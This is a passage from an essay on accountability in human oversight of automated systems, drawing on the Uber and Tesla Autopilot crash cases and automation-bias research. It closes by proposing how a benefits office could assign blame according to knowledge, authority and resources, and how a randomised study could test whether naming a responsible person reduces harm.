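The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Instead, she streamed a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the crash. The software's warning came too late to help, but her duty to watch the road didn't depend on it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to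 four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time.

Uber had also made the car more dangerous. Its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although operators often encountered people doing so. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. It was programmed not to brake hard merely to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference.

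About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. A camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber knew that operators used their phones, because the checks it did make had caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

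The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of precautions against inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so prosecutors had to decide whom to charge.

The local prosecutor's office, which had worked with Uber before, passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why, and sent the case back for further review. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior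 Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She had the training, time and means to brake but chose to watch a show, so it is fair to blame her for that. But the criminal case did not address who had removed the second operator or left the recordings unwatched.

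Uber's tests also became safer independently of her prosecution. After internal and external reviews, Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a second operator back in each car, cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and the Volvo's emergency braking kept on. It made these changes more than four years before Vasquez pleaded guilty. Her conviction may deter other operators from watching television, but it could not have fixed the cars' braking.

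### A Florida jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone and hit a parked car at 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

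In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the award as $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million split between them. The $200 million is punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla, and makes up over 80 per cent of the total. McGee had already settled with the victims.

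The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, November 2026). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

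The association is right that a carmaker can't stop every reckless driver, but some recklessness is predictable. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers using such systems stop paying attention. And if Tesla did mislead McGee, it is partly responsible for what he believed about the car.

The two cases are hard to compare because a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a civil verdict. Still, Uber hired, trained and filmed its driver, so it had more control over her than Tesla had over a customer. Uber's settlement compensated the family, but no jury decided what share of the fault was Uber's.

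Jalopnik also says that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict. The settlements suggest that the company wants to avoid another trial, but they don't show that its cars have become safer.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability makes people less prone to automation bias. Participants did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to report and were less likely to follow its wrong advice.

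Professional pilots may respond differently. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made little difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Both experiments are old and used simulators, so they are weak evidence about a benefits official who has been approving claims for a year.

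What people are accountable for also matters. An official can answer for whether the refusal was right, or for how she decided, including whether she opened the bank statement and recorded her reasons. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their decision-making to a well-informed person whose opinion they don't know. People who know the listener's opinion tend to say what the listener wants to hear.

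Results are also a poor way to judge one reviewer. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, an official who approves everything unread is right just as often. A colleague who catches half of the errors and adds none is right 99 per cent of the time. In a sample of 50 claims, the official would make one mistake on average and the colleague 0.5, too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. A supervisor could learn more by checking whether each of them opens the files.

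An official can follow rules about how to decide without considering the evidence, for example by opening every bank statement without reading it. The office could therefore hold reviewers accountable mainly for how they decide, and hold the manager accountable for the results, because she sees enough cases for the error rate to be informative.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Automation may weaken the sense of responsibility that accountability depends on. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, but feeling in control had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

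People can also feel less responsible and still decide well, as some participants did in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues.

Feeling responsible for a decision doesn't settle whether someone is morally responsible for it. An official who ignores a bank statement open in front of her is to blame even if the "approve" button makes her feel that the computer decided. A more conscientious colleague may lie awake over a wrong refusal even though she had no way of knowing it was wrong.

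Onlookers can misjudge responsibility too, as the experiments about the nurse and the hospital's priority system suggested. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty cars.

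A person's involvement may also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. If AI makes legal decisions seem less legitimate, as the study cited by Crootof and colleagues found, an official's signature might make a refusal easier to accept. That effect is fair if she read the file, but not if she spent two minutes on it and signs off on nearly everything.

The benefits office could test whether its letters mislead people by showing members of the public the same refusal with one of three notes. The note would say that an official reviewed it, reviewed it for two minutes, or reviewed it for half an hour. If people trust the first note as much as the third, and the real reviews take two minutes, the office's letters are misleading.

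### Matching responsibility to knowledge, authority and resources

The two conditions for blame lead to a rule about whom an office should name.

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she could have known about the danger and could have done something about it.
2. In an organisation, doing something takes authority, such as permission to overturn a refusal, and resources, such as time to read the file.
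3. It is therefore fair to blame her only as far as her knowledge, authority and resources would have allowed her to prevent the harm.
4. If somebody else decided how much of these she had, that person is responsible for any shortage.

The rule also makes sense if the aim is only to prevent harm. A threat of blame can't make someone do what she has no means of doing, but it can make her protect herself, for example by demanding documents she doesn't need.

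A director who refuses to read the test results can't use ignorance as an excuse. On Kiener's view, a director may owe a family an explanation even when she isn't to blame.

The table applies the rule to three people at the benefits office, assuming that the manager has the powers that tracing seemed to require.

| | Knowledge | Authority | Resources | Fair grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
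| Reviewer | Sees "income above threshold" but not the calculation | Can only send a note to her supervisor | Two minutes a claim | Ignoring a mistake she could see, or not reporting a problem she noticed |
| Manager | Has the test results and complaints | Can suspend automatic refusals | Has staff to check a sample of files | Not looking for patterns, or not acting on one |
| Supplier | Knows the income rule, but not what happens to families | Can change the software | Has engineers | Not testing the rule, hiding its limits, or ignoring reports of errors |

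The reviewer is the worst person to name. She handles 227 claims a day, and a ten-minute call about each one would take about 38 hours. Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways human involvement can fail into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures. The reviewer's lack of time and power is a workflow failure, and the missing calculation is an interface failure. Even some failures grouped under the person, such as fatigue and overload, may come from the workload someone else gave her.

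The manager is a better choice, but only while she has these powers. If the director cuts her staff so far that nobody can check the sample, the director is responsible for the errors a check would have found. To document such problems, the office could let anyone it names as responsible report in writing that she lacks the time or authority for the job. Her superior would then have to fix the problem or accept responsibility for what she misses.

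The supplier could say that it never heard about the refused families, but this is a good excuse only if it asked. The contract could require the office to report errors and the supplier to correct them by a deadline. It could also bar the supplier from hiding the income rule from the manager.

### What would show that naming someone reduces harm

Finding out would require comparing offices, because naming a responsible person usually coincides with new training, money or public attention. Suppose the ministry has 40 local benefits offices and randomly assigns ten to each of four groups.

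1. The office names nobody.
2. It names the reviewer and changes nothing else.
3. It names a manager and gives her the test results, the power to suspend refusals and staff to check files.
4. It gives a manager the same things but does not make her answer for the results.

Independent caseworkers would then read a random sample of refusals from each group. The study could not rely on errors the offices report themselves, because a named person has a reason to hide them. If 4 per cent of refusals are wrong to begin with, each group would need about 1,140 files for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 2 per cent. It would need more if the offices differ a lot.

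The caseworkers should also count overpayments and delays, since a frightened official can avoid wrongful refusals by approving every claim or putting off decisions. For each kind of wrongful refusal, they should measure the time from the first case until each office has corrected the cause and repaid everyone affected.

If the third group makes fewer mistakes than the fourth, naming the manager helped. If those two groups do equally well, and both do better than the first, the improvement came from the information, power and staff. If the second group reports fewer errors than the first but the caseworkers find just as many, naming the reviewer has only discouraged her from reporting them.
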